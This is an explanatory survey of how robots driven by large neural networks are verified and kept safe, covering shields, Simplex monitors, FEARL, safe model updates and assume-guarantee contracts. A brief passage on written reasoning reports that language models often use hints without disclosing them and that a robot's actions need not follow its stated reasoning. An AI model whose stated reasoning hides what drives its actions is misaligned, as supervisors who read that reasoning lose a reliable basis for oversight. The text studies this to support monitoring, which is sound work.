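π0 is about 24 times the size of the largest network in the competition and about 1,900 times the size of the attention network for braking. These ratios probably understate the difference, because the competition's network was tractable only for very narrow questions.

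In their survey of formal methods for learned robot behaviour, Manganaris and colleagues conclude that the growth in complexity that made such robots capable also seems to limit confidence in them. They also point out that developers normally specify behaviour through demonstrations or rewards, which cannot express a complicated requirement precisely.

Formal specifications are still useful for testing these models. Signal temporal logic, an extension of temporal logic that the survey describes, can express a requirement such as "for the next 10 seconds, stay at least 0.5 metres from the person". It also gives each run a score. If the closest approach was 0.62 metres, the score is 0.12, and a negative score means a violation. A program can then search for the situations with the lowest scores, a method called falsification. This finds faults efficiently, but finding none does not prove that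 there are none.

Large robot models are making robots useful. Wang and colleagues list household cleaning, cloth folding and driving screws among the skills these models have made possible. Developers usually report how often a robot succeeds at such tasks, but a success rate doesn't distinguish dropping a part from swinging an arm towards a worker.

### "Verification" that proves nothing

The word "verification" often appears in recent robotics papers about these models, where it usually refers to a learned scorer. The robot's model proposes several action chunks, a second network scores them, and the robot carries out the one with the best score.

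For example, Wang and colleagues' method, Temporal Verification, uses a scorer that gives each chunk a number called its energy, with lower being better. They train the scorer on pairs of movements, one made by a human demonstrator and the other a worse alternative. Some alternatives come from another moment of the same demonstration, and others come from the robot's own model, run with fewer repetitions than usual. Training penalises the scorer unless the demonstrator's movement has a lower energy than the alternative by at least a set margin. If the margin is 1 and the energies are 2 for the demonstrator's movement and 2.5 for the alternative, the penalty is 0.5, and it falls to zero once the difference reaches 1.

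The method raised success rates by 6 to 18 percentage points and made the movements smoother, while adding less than 0.15% to the number of parameters. But the scorer only ranks the candidates against one another, so if every proposed chunk would hit a person, it still picks one of them. The method improves the robot's performance but does not formally verify it, because there is no stated property for the chunk to satisfy and the scorer is itself a trained network that can be wrong.

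### Looking at internal features

Engineers who can't prove anything about a large network may still learn something from its internal workings. In one small example, Păsăreanu and colleagues studied TaxiNet with a tool that looks for patterns in the outputs of the network's units when its estimates are wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One resulting rule sets eight conditions on seven units, for instance that unit 85 in one layer outputs no more than −0.998. The rule matched 755 of 5,554 test pictures, and the network was wrong on all 755.

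The rule is as explicit as those of the Care-O-bot household robot, but nobody can say what it means. Unit 85 might respond to shadows, worn paint or some pattern that has no name. An engineer can use the rule to predict that an estimate will be bad without learning why.

Its perfect record is also less impressive than it looks, because the tool derived the rule from those same pictures. When Păsăreanu and colleagues applied a selection of such rules to their main set of 11,108 pictures, the rules rejected 1,983. The average heading error fell from 7.86 degrees for the full set to 6.39 for the remaining pictures. This is a real improvement, but the rules clearly missed many bad estimates.

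Larger models are harder to inspect this way. TaxiNet's rules draw on 160 units, while a vision-language-action model has many thousands, and its outputs are movements whose correctness depends on what happens next. Ladner and Althoff also found that small changes in wording can alter the explanation of a language model, which is a reason for caution because these robot models contain language models. Features of this kind are useful for finding faults and deciding what to test, but they are weak evidence that no fault exists.

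### Written reasoning

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a robot that does this produces text that resembles the stored beliefs of a BDI agent. A supervisor might read "the cup is near the edge, so I will approach from the left" and object before the arm moves. Anyone can read such text without special tools.

The resemblance is misleading because a BDI agent selects a plan only if its stored beliefs satisfy the plan's conditions, while a neural network's movements need not follow from the sentences it writes. The network could write that the cup is near the edge and then move as if the cup were not. The flow-matching design may produce no sentences at all, because it converts the instruction and pictures into numbers and those numbers into movements.

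Experiments have shown this risk in language models. When researchers put a hint about the answer into a question, models often use the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The text is still worth reading because a supervisor who sees a dangerous plan has a reason to stop the robot, though they can't be sure that the robot will follow a harmless one.

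## What can be guaranteed when a component cannot be inspected or keeps learning?

An engineer who can't verify a component can still limit what it can do, usually by putting a small, checkable program between it and the motors to stop dangerous commands from taking effect. The guarantee depends on that program, the sensors it uses and a model of how the robot moves. Because it doesn't depend on the component's size, it can apply even to a neural network with billions of parameters. But it covers only the dangers someone has specified, and it may no longer hold when the robot or its surroundings change.

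### Four ways to limit a component

A governor keeps a component's output within a permitted range, as a mechanical governor limits an engine's speed. Luckcuck recommends one for machine-learning components whose mistakes could cause a failure. The example is a driverless car whose classifier switches between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" because somebody is pushing a bicycle across the road. The governor can't determine which answer is right, but it can make the car slow down and prepare to stop if the classifier hasn't settled on one within a set time.

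In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, often a neural network, normally drives the robot, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified backup controller when danger approaches. The switch has to happen while the robot is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as a safe state from which the backup controller can keep the robot in recoverable states from then on. For example, a robot that travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 50 cm to stop. If it is heading for a wall 40 cm away, it hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is no longer recoverable because it can't stop in time.

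A shield is a run-time component that replaces actions that would violate a safety property. An algorithm derives the shield's rules from the property, so engineers don't write them by hand.

A logical barrier is a software limit on where a robot may go. Luckcuck suggests that engineers can set it far enough inside the physical fence to leave room for slowing down. The robot in the earlier example needed 0.94 metres to stop, so its barrier would have to be at least that far inside the fence. If a BDI agent makes the robot's decisions, an engineer can also prove that the agent never chooses to cross the barrier. The robot could still cross by accident, so Luckcuck recommends a run-time monitor as well, and the fence remains in case the software fails.

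### How an algorithm derives a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A learning program controls the valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Each new valve setting must also last at least three seconds, to limit wear.

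The algorithm treats this as a game in which the controller chooses the valve setting and the flow can then take any value within the stated limits. It first marks every state that breaks a rule as lost. It then marks as lost every state in which every valve setting could lead to a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In each remaining state, at least one valve setting is certain to lead to another remaining state, and the shield permits only such settings.

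The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. A tank holding 94 litres could therefore reach 100, which the rules exclude. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away in the three seconds after it closes.

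The game has only 602 states. The effort to build it depends on the safety property and the simplified model of the tank, so the same shield would work for a lookup table or a very large neural network. The shield blocks an action only if the model allows that action to end in a violation, so it interferes as little as possible.

However, the shield's guarantee holds only if the model is right. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The algorithm counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, so the shield guarantees nothing after a departure.

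### One control cycle, step by step

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The main controller is a neural network with 769 parameters, and the backup is an ordinary feedback controller. Both run on one chip, but a program called a hypervisor divides the chip into two isolated parts, and only the trusted part has access to the sensors and the motor. A control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds:

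1. The trusted part reads the angles of the arm and the pole and calculates how fast each is changing.
2. It sends these four numbers to the network, which returns a motor command.
3. The monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where x is the list of four numbers and P is a fixed table of weights. An index of 0 means perfect balance, and any value below 1 means that the backup controller should be able to bring the pole upright again.
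4. If the index is below 1 and the network has answered in time, the trusted part sends the network's command to the motor. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.
5. Once the backup controller has taken over, it stays in charge until the index falls below 0.1. This prevents rapid switching back and forth.

When somebody pushed the pole hard, the network's commands drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which recovered the balance. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete exchange with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, which left almost no time to spare. The monitor treats a late answer as a fault, so a delay would not have been dangerous.

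The monitor checks only the present state, so a bad enough command could still carry the pole from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one within a single cycle. Nesti and colleagues say a full guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state. They left this out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That is a sensible choice for a laboratory pendulum, but it means the evidence for the design's safety comes partly from testing.

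They applied the same design to a rover that can travel at about 3 metres per second. As the rover gets closer to an obstacle, the trusted part limits its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, then stops it until a person gives permission to continue. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two laser scans. When the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the trusted part slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still finished the course. But they set these limits by experiment, because the wheels slid on the floor. They also made the zones at the sides smaller, since larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide.

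Simplex normally requires a verified backup controller, which can be hard to provide. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative. The machine always stores a safe path that it has already checked and can return to at any time, and it accepts a new command only if it finds another safe path from wherever that command leads. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In their case study of F-16 aircraft flying in groups, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. This approach requires checks that are fast enough to run during flight.

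### FEARL: verifying only the part that acts

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), a system for robots that use large models to interpret pictures and instructions. FEARL divides the software into two networks. The large one condenses the picture and the instruction into a summary of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small one, which has two layers of 32 units each, picks the action from this summary and readings from trusted sensors. Corsi and colleagues verify only the small network.

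In the indoor task, a wheeled robot has to reach a coloured area named in the instruction. Its trusted sensor is a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions, up to 3 metres. The robot can turn left, turn right or go forward. One of its five safety rules forbids going forward if the three middle beams all measure less than 20 cm.

The small network must satisfy each rule for every possible summary, so the result holds even if the large model processes the picture or the instruction incorrectly. The summary needs fixed limits because the verifier has to cover its whole range.

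A verifier called ε-ProVe divides the possible inputs into boxes and looks for those in which the small network's actions always satisfy the rules. At run time, if the input falls in one of these certified boxes, the robot carries out the network's action without a further check. For any other input, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. FEARL takes this combination from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

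| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Verification time | Violations, without → with shield | Success, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a disc around a square | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom large model | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Four-legged outdoor robot | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

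The shield removed all the violations in these tests. Corsi and colleagues describe its effect on performance as small, which is fair for three of the tasks but not for the vision-language-action model, whose success rate fell by 12 percentage points. The shield replaced just 1.13% of that robot's actions, but a replacement only has to be safe and may not help the robot reach its goal. An indoor run ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something or has taken 500 steps, so the share of runs that used all 500 steps must have risen from about 17% to 32%.

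That robot also had a larger certified share than the one with the custom model, but needed about nine times as many replacements. The certified share measures how much of the possible input range is covered, while how often the shield acts depends on which inputs the robot meets and what the network proposes for them.

The same distinction weakens the certificate, which is probabilistic. ε-ProVe works by sampling, and its settings aim for at least 99.99% confidence that the network breaks a rule in no more than 0.5% of the certified volume. Corsi and colleagues prove that the share of steps with a violation is then at most

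0.005 × (certified share) × (peak density)

where the peak density is 1 if the robot meets all inputs equally often, and higher if it meets some more often than others. For the indoor robot with the custom model, a peak density of 1 gives a limit of 0.4% of steps. If the robot meets some inputs 100 times as often as an even spread would imply, the limit rises to 39%, which is useless as a safety guarantee. The shield doesn't check actions in the certified boxes, so it can't catch these errors. With five rules and three actions, checking every step would probably cost little and would close this gap.

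Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of the indoor system on a physical robot, without retraining it. They certified 77.1% of its inputs, at a lower confidence of 97.6%. In 18 trials with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times (61.1%) and never hit anything. Without the shield, it reached its goal just as often but collided in 27.8% of trials. If the shield had made no difference, the chance of 18 trials without a collision would have been only about 0.3%, so the shield almost certainly helped. But 18 trials are too few to show that collisions are rare, because the result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

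### Four conditions, and how each can fail

Such guarantees hold only if trusted sensors can detect the danger, a safe action still exists, the monitor can intervene in time, and somebody can write down the safety property. Details of the FEARL robot show how each condition can fail.

**The sensors detect the danger.** When the physical robot's scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, which it treats as clear floor. The shield therefore can't detect an obstacle that returns no usable reflection. Recording zero would be safer, but every failed reading could then make the robot avoid an obstacle that isn't there. Keeping the safety sensor separate from the others helps. In one trial, a tracking device reported the wrong position, and the robot lost its way but continued to avoid obstacles.

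**A safe action must still exist.** Obstacles close on the left rule out turning left and going forward, and obstacles close on the right rule out turning right and going forward. With obstacles close on both sides, the rules forbid all three actions, and the robot has no stop or reverse action. The water tank's shield avoids this problem because its algorithm looks ahead and excludes states with no safe action, whereas FEARL's rules use only the current readings. Adding a stop action would solve the problem for this robot.

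**The monitor must intercept in time.** The physical robot averages its last three to five scans to reduce noise, at about ten scans a second. Suppose it averages five, the floor ahead has been clear for 3 metres, and somebody puts a foot down 10 cm in front of the robot. After four scans of the foot, the average is still above 60 cm, so no rule applies. The average falls below 20 cm only at the fifth scan, 0.4 seconds after the first. At the simulated robot's top speed of 25 cm per second, the robot would have reached the foot by then.

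The monitor must also detect danger while there is still time to prevent harm. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that ordinary software can often stop and recover after breaking a rule, but a car can't undo a collision. A monitor for the rule "stay at least a foot from other cars" therefore has to check whether the car still has room to stop at its present speed. Luckcuck adds that the robot's design must let the monitor block a command, which is impossible if the network's output goes straight to the motors.

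**Somebody can write the property down.** The rules can refer only to what the trusted sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule against putting a glass cup near the edge of a table. Only the camera can identify a glass cup, so FEARL cannot express this rule. Simple rules can also miss cases. As printed, each indoor rule applies only when all the beams in a group measure less than 20 cm. Neighbouring beams are about 6 cm apart at that distance, so a thin chair leg might block just one beam and trigger no rule.

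### When the network keeps learning

A proof about a network applies only to one particular set of weights. The two-unit network from the earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), never has a negative output for x between 0 and 2. If further training changes the second unit's output weight from −1 to −2.5, then f(2) = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the old proof no longer applies.

Verifying the network again before using the new weights works well for occasional updates, but is too slow for a robot that learns continuously. FEARL's outdoor network has only two small layers, yet verifying it took 55 minutes. If the robot updated that network once a minute, it would produce another 54 versions before the verifier finished the first.

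Another approach is to prove in advance which changes are harmless. If w is the second unit's output weight, the lowest output for x between 1 and 2 is either 1 or 2 − w, so the output is never negative as long as w is at most 2. The robot may then train on any data, provided that it resets w to 2 whenever training raises it above 2. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) computes such limits for whole networks. Its method performed at least as well as existing ways of preventing networks from forgetting what they had learned, and those existing methods offer no guarantee.

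*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) adapts the method to programs that learn by trial and error. An engineer first labels every action that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The software then calculates a range for each of the network's weights so that any network within those ranges picks a safe action in every labelled situation. After each training step, the software moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

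They tested this in two grid worlds, including Frozen Lake, where the program has to cross ice without falling into a hole. Programs trained with this method continued to behave safely on the original task while adapting to a new one. With a common alternative, which only penalises changes to important weights, programs stopped meeting the safety constraints.

The guarantee covers only the original task. If the new task has a hole in a different place, the old labels don't mark it. Looking one step ahead is enough on a grid, but not for a vehicle that needs several steps to stop. The method also relies on bound propagation, which becomes less precise in deeper networks, so it allows only smaller changes. The method is promising for preserving safe behaviour in small networks, but these experiments are far from a working robot.

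A shield allows more freedom, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights. The water tank's shield works from the start of training, however badly the program behaves. But the program may never learn to behave safely without the shield. If it receives the normal reward after the shield replaces an unsafe action, training doesn't discourage it from proposing that action again. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that a shield which corrects actions must stay on after training. Anisimov and colleagues object that shields can hide the fact that a network has lost the ability to behave safely, which would become apparent only if the shield failed.

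*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by retraining the network while the system runs. When the network proposes something potentially unsafe, the backup controller takes over, the system retrains the network, and control later returns to the network. The paper applies this method to a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. The safety guarantee still comes from the monitor and the backup, but the network should need them less often.

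FEARL's verification covers every possible summary from the large model, so developers could retrain that model without verifying the small network again. They would still have to repeat the driving tests, because the robot might encounter uncertified inputs more often with the retrained model.

### When the world departs from the model

Even if the software never changes, a proof about a robot's motion stops applying when the world no longer fits the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for detecting this mismatch. The method automatically derives a monitor from a model already proved safe, along with a proof that the monitor checks the right conditions. If the robot's behaviour stops matching the model, the monitor triggers a fallback action.

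Their example is another water tank. Let x be the current level, m the maximum level and ε the longest time between two decisions. The controller may choose any flow f into the tank up to (m − x)/ε, because the tank then can't overflow before the next decision. If m is 100 litres, x is 98 litres and ε is 4 seconds, f may be at most 0.5 litres per second.

The monitor checks the controller's command before the valve moves. If a neural network outputs 0.8 litres per second, the level could reach 101.2, so the monitor rejects the command and the fallback acts instead. Mitsch and Platzer prove that replacing rejected commands keeps the system safe, provided the physical model is correct.

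The monitor also checks whether the water behaves as the model predicts. At 0.4 litres per second, the level should be 99.6 litres after 4 seconds. If the sensor reads 99.9, extra water is coming from somewhere and the proof no longer applies. The fallback can then close the valve, but the extra water is already in the tank. The tank doesn't overflow in this case because the leak adds only 0.075 litres per second. A leak of more than 0.1 would have made it overflow before the monitor took its next reading. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if the real system can't depart from the model by more than a known amount. The fallback also needs working equipment, since it can't close a stuck valve.

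Real sensors are never exact, so a monitor that required a perfect match would trigger the fallback constantly. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper extends the method to sensor errors and to disturbances such as slipping wheels. But if each reading in the example may be wrong by 0.2 litres, measurement error alone could explain the 99.9, and the monitor wouldn't react. The controller then has to keep a larger margin for leaks that the monitor can't detect.

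A correct monitor must still be turned into a working program. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex expresses its conditions in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors are a problem here too. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues developed a chain of tools that turns the monitors into executable programs and proves each step, and they ran the programs on ordinary commercial robot hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that a different kind of monitor, which checks requirements directly, was used on the debris-collecting satellite arm and detected faults that researchers had introduced on purpose.

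A fallback keeps the robot safe but usually interrupts its work, so some researchers try to update the model instead. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes proofs that assume only limits on some unknown quantities. The robot tightens these limits as it gathers observations, and nobody has to repeat the proof. In the earlier example of a slippery floor, a robot that could count on only half its braking power had to keep 4.26 metres from an approaching obstacle. If its observations established that it had at least 80%, the same formula would require only 2.82 metres. The shorter distance is safe only while the observations remain valid, and a spill around the next corner could make them wrong.

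*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) handles uncertainty about the model by keeping several candidate models, each with its own proof. The robot takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and discards a model when observations contradict it. For instance, if another vehicle might be driving straight on or turning, the robot leaves room for both until the vehicle's movements rule one out. This lets the robot become less cautious as it learns, but the guarantee requires at least one of the candidate models to be right.

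## How are results about separate parts combined for a whole robot?

A robot that locates itself with a camera, plans routes by explicit rules and steers with control equations needs several kinds of checking, because no single tool handles all three well. AJPF, the model checker for BDI agents, generally can't check how other programs exchange messages, and a neural-network verifier can't analyse an agent's plans. Engineers therefore check each part with a suitable method, then have to work out what the separate results imply about the whole robot. One way to do this is to write down exactly what each part needs from the others and what it provides to them.

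### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states that a component guarantees one property if its inputs satisfy another. Suppose a round robot crosses a warehouse at 1 metre per second. A camera and a neural network estimate its position from markings on the floor, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers along it.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and network | The markings are visible and the light is within the tested range | The estimated position is within 0.10 m of the true one |
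| Planner | The estimate is within 0.10 m, and the map shows every fixed obstacle | The path leaves 0.50 m between the robot and every fixed obstacle, and the controller receives the estimate unchanged |
| Controller | The estimate is within 0.10 m | The robot stays within 0.25 m of the path |

The engineer joins the contracts by checking that each guarantee is at least as strong as the assumption it has to support. The camera guarantees the 0.10 m that the planner and the controller both need. The path has 0.50 m of clearance and the robot strays from it by at most 0.25 m, so at least 0.25 m remains. The combined claim is that the robot stays at least 0.25 m from every fixed obstacle if the markings are visible, the light is within the tested range and the map is complete.

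This claim no longer includes a condition on position errors, because one component's guarantee meets the others' assumptions. The remaining conditions are about the warehouse, and no component guarantees them. The claim does not cover people or other moving obstacles. If the camera were accurate only to within 0.15 m, its guarantee would not meet the controller's assumption, and the engineer would have to improve the camera or redo the controller's proof for a larger error.

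*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) gives formal rules for combining results about separate components. Each component has a contract, written A → ◇G, which means that if an input satisfies the assumption A, the component eventually produces an output that satisfies the guarantee G. For two connected components, if A₁ → ◇G₁ and A₂ → ◇G₂, and G₁ always implies A₂, then A₁ → ◇G₂. The same rule applies to a chain of any length, and other rules cover components that send results to several others or receive results from several.

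The word "eventually" makes these contracts easy to combine but sets no time limit. If the position estimate reaches the warehouse robot's controller 0.2 seconds late, the robot has already moved 0.20 m, twice the permitted error. Luckcuck and colleagues expect engineers to replace "eventually" with exact time limits later in development.

Another difficulty is that feedback can make two contracts depend on each other. For example, the camera may see the markings only while the robot is near its path, and the robot may stay near its path only while the camera works. The basic rules for combining contracts don't allow this circular reasoning. Engineers can often avoid it by arguing one step at a time, as with the invariants for motion control. They show that the robot starts on its path and that, whenever it is near the path at one step, the camera is accurate enough to keep it there until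 the next.

### When one guarantee is only a test result

Suppose the controller's guarantee is a theorem, but the camera's is based on a test in which the error was at most 0.10 m in 99.9% of frames. At 10 frames a second, the camera takes 36,000 frames an hour, and the proof does not cover about 36 of them.

The theorem assumes that every frame is accurate. A frame that breaks this assumption may not cause a collision, and an error of 0.11 m would probably do no harm, but the test score doesn't show how large the other errors are. After the first bad frame, the robot may be too far from its path for the theorem to apply, even when accurate estimates resume. If bad frames occur at random, the first comes after 1,000 frames on average, or 100 seconds. The engineer can therefore claim that the controller keeps the robot within 0.25 m of its path for as long as every estimate is accurate, and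 that 99.9% of estimates were accurate in the test conditions. These results don't justify claiming that the robot is proved safe, or that it is "99.9% safe".

A stronger theorem would help, for example that the robot also stays safe through three bad frames in a row and recovers at the next good one. Then only a run of four or more bad frames is dangerous, and the likelihood of such a run depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning that one error makes another more likely.

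If the errors are independent, the chance that four particular frames in a row are all bad is 0.001⁴, or one in a trillion. With 36,000 frames an hour, such a run would begin about once in 28 million hours. But if low sunlight through a window causes all 36 bad frames in a row, the robot travels 3.6 metres without a reliable position, and this could happen every hour. Both cameras score 99.9%, so the engineer also needs to know how long runs of bad frames last and what causes them.

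Correlation also makes the test weaker evidence. Ten thousand consecutive frames come from a single drive of about 17 minutes, perhaps in one kind of light, so we learn much less from them than from 10,000 frames recorded on separate occasions.

Adding a second sensor raises the same problem if dust can blind both at once. When engineers don't know how failures are related, they can add the probabilities to get an upper limit that holds for any correlation. For instance, if the camera breaks its contract on one journey in 1,000 and the planner on one in 5,000, then at least one of them fails on at most six journeys in 5,000. This limit may be too high to be useful.

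### Four checks on a nuclear inspection rover

Luckcuck and colleagues tried their contracts on a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear waste store. They checked each of the rover's four main components in a different way.

| Component | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Reading the code | It reports only one position at a time |
| Navigation | 47 simulated journeys to random places | The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its goal on average |
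| BDI agent | Model checking with AJPF | It inspects, moves on or leaves as its contract requires |
| Radiation sensor software | Proof by hand | It sorts readings correctly into green, orange and red |

They read the localisation code instead of testing it because their simulator produced no sensor noise, so a test would have shown little.

Navigation is the weakest part of the combined argument. Luckcuck and colleagues set a tolerance of 25 cm and judged the contract met because the average error was smaller, but the worst journey ended 43 cm from the goal. Even if the tolerance applies separately to the two directions on the map, the largest permitted error would be about 35 cm, so at least one journey missed the standard. The proof about the agent nevertheless assumes that the rover arrives.

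The study also shows how translating a contract for a particular tool can change a property. The contract requires the agent to inspect each waypoint, but the "inspect" action in the agent's program doesn't name one. A program could therefore skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy the translated property by inspecting waypoint 5. Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and checked another version, based on the agent's beliefs about which waypoints it had inspected.

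The agent's contract also still differs from one of the original requirements. The requirement is that the rover continue unless the radiation level is red, but the contract sends it to the exit at orange as well. A proof that the agent meets its contract therefore doesn't establish that the rover meets the requirement as written, though the stricter rule may be sensible.

Contracts also need a system with identifiable parts. Luckcuck and colleagues judged their approach applicable to 20 of 56 earlier verification studies. It didn't suit swarms with an unspecified number of robots, or machines built as a single block. A vision-language-action model that turns pictures directly into movements would presumably have the same problem, because it has few places to attach a contract.

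### The simulated Curiosity rover

People on Earth make most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars, and a message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to arrive. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated rover a BDI agent that makes the decisions. The rover drives between three waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and should not open its arm and mast in strong wind.

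| Part of the system | Method | Example of what they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AJPF | If it orders a move to a waypoint, it eventually believes it is there |
| Link between the agent and its surroundings | Dafny | It selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | A model checker for communicating programs | Each order reaches the correct device and eventually gets a result |
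| Assumptions about wind and radiation | Run-time monitors | Readings are never negative, and conditions count as "fine" if both are below 5 |

Cardoso and colleagues report verifying these properties and describe no faults found during verification. The study mainly demonstrates that four methods can cover different parts of one robot. Dafny and the monitors are the most closely connected, because a monitor checks during operation what the Dafny proof had to assume.

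The other results are less closely connected. The agent's property presumably depends on an assumption that moves succeed, since a rover stuck in sand might never reach its waypoint. The check on messages establishes only that the agent eventually gets a result, which could be a report of failure. Cardoso and colleagues did not prove a theorem about the whole rover, and left linking their results to future work.

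### A gripper for space debris

The satellite arm that collects space debris is a stricter test because researchers also ran its software on hardware. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, started with an almost finished program. A depth camera records the target as a cloud of 3D points. The software filters the cloud, finds a good place to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, and directs the arm to grasp the nozzle and pull it closer.

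The team derived 20 requirements from two general ones, that the arm should grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and that it should not collide with the target. They used Dafny to prove requirements about the filtering and the choice of grip, and built monitors for eight requirements, including one they had also proved. Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. The team met one of these by placing the camera at the required distance and another by keeping the target still, and they checked the third by watching the arm move.

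The proofs cover a Dafny version of the software, with simplified replacements for library functions in the original Python. A guarantee can be true and still not give the next component what it needs. For example, the filtered point cloud must never be empty. If one filtering step would remove every point, the Dafny version meets this requirement by returning the original cloud, but the component that chooses a grip may then receive background points that the step was supposed to remove.

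To test the monitors, Farrell and colleagues deliberately reduced the gripping force to 40 newtons, below the required 180. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for gripping force and pulling distance both reported violations. The monitors analysed recorded logs, so the experiment shows that they can detect this fault but not that they could have prevented the robot from losing the target.

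The monitors also found problems that nobody had planted. In simulation, the arm met its requirements for pulling distance and gripping force. On the physical test rig, the arm's safety mode limited how far it could pull, and the gripper couldn't always reach its maximum force of 180 newtons. Farrell and colleagues then lowered the minimum pulling distance by a third and accepted any force from 100 to 180 newtons, a range they based on experiments.

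Changing a requirement can be the right response, since a gripper that must always deliver its maximum force has no margin. But the new requirement supports a weaker claim. If another component's contract assumed 180 newtons, engineers would have to recheck it. Someone would also need evidence that 100 newtons is enough in orbit.

### Proof, simulation and trials as checks on one another

With contracts, engineers use different methods for different parts. They can also apply several methods to the same part and compare the results. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) call this corroborative verification and validation in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. They used it for BERT 2, a robot that hands a table leg to a person during assembly. The robot should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure are all correct.

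| Method | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking with PRISM | Every run of a simplified handover, with probabilities | Most physical detail |
| Simulation | The robot's real code with a simulated person, in many test runs | Runs that nobody generated |
| Trials with people | The real robot and its users | Rare events and tests too dangerous to carry out |

If the three methods disagree about a requirement, the robot, one of the models or the written requirement is wrong. Suppose the model checker finds that the robot always releases the leg in time, but in trials the robot sometimes holds on. The engineers might discover that the model treats grip pressure as a yes or no, while the real sensor's readings waver around the threshold. They would add this to the model and run the check again. A counterexample from the model checker can also suggest a situation to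 try in simulation and, if it is safe, with people.

Webster and colleagues found discrepancies, and refined their models and requirements until the three methods agreed. Agreement is stronger evidence than any single result, but the methods are not fully independent. If the team misunderstands what a safe handover requires and builds that mistake into all three, the methods will agree on the wrong answer, which is another case of correlated errors.

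In a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, which Luckcuck cites, even a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 field bugs, so engineers can look for many faults in simulation before taking a robot outdoors. However, the study covered only one robot, and the researchers already knew what the bugs were, which made them easier to reproduce than unknown bugs are to find. The debris gripper's problems came from hardware limits, which a simulation reveals only if somebody has included them.

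### Can the results become one level of confidence?

According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, how to combine the results of different techniques is still an open question. The questions it raises are whether some techniques deserve more confidence than others, whether anyone can calculate an overall level of confidence, and how engineers can be sure that two techniques verified the same property.

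Combining results can be hard, as in the case of an inspection rover that crosses a grid while avoiding obstacles and recharging its battery. Researchers could model-check the rover's detailed planner only on grids of up to 4 by 4 squares. They then proved the same kind of property for a simplified planner on grids of any size. There is no standard formula for how much confidence to draw from the two results together, when the first uses a more accurate model but the second covers more situations.

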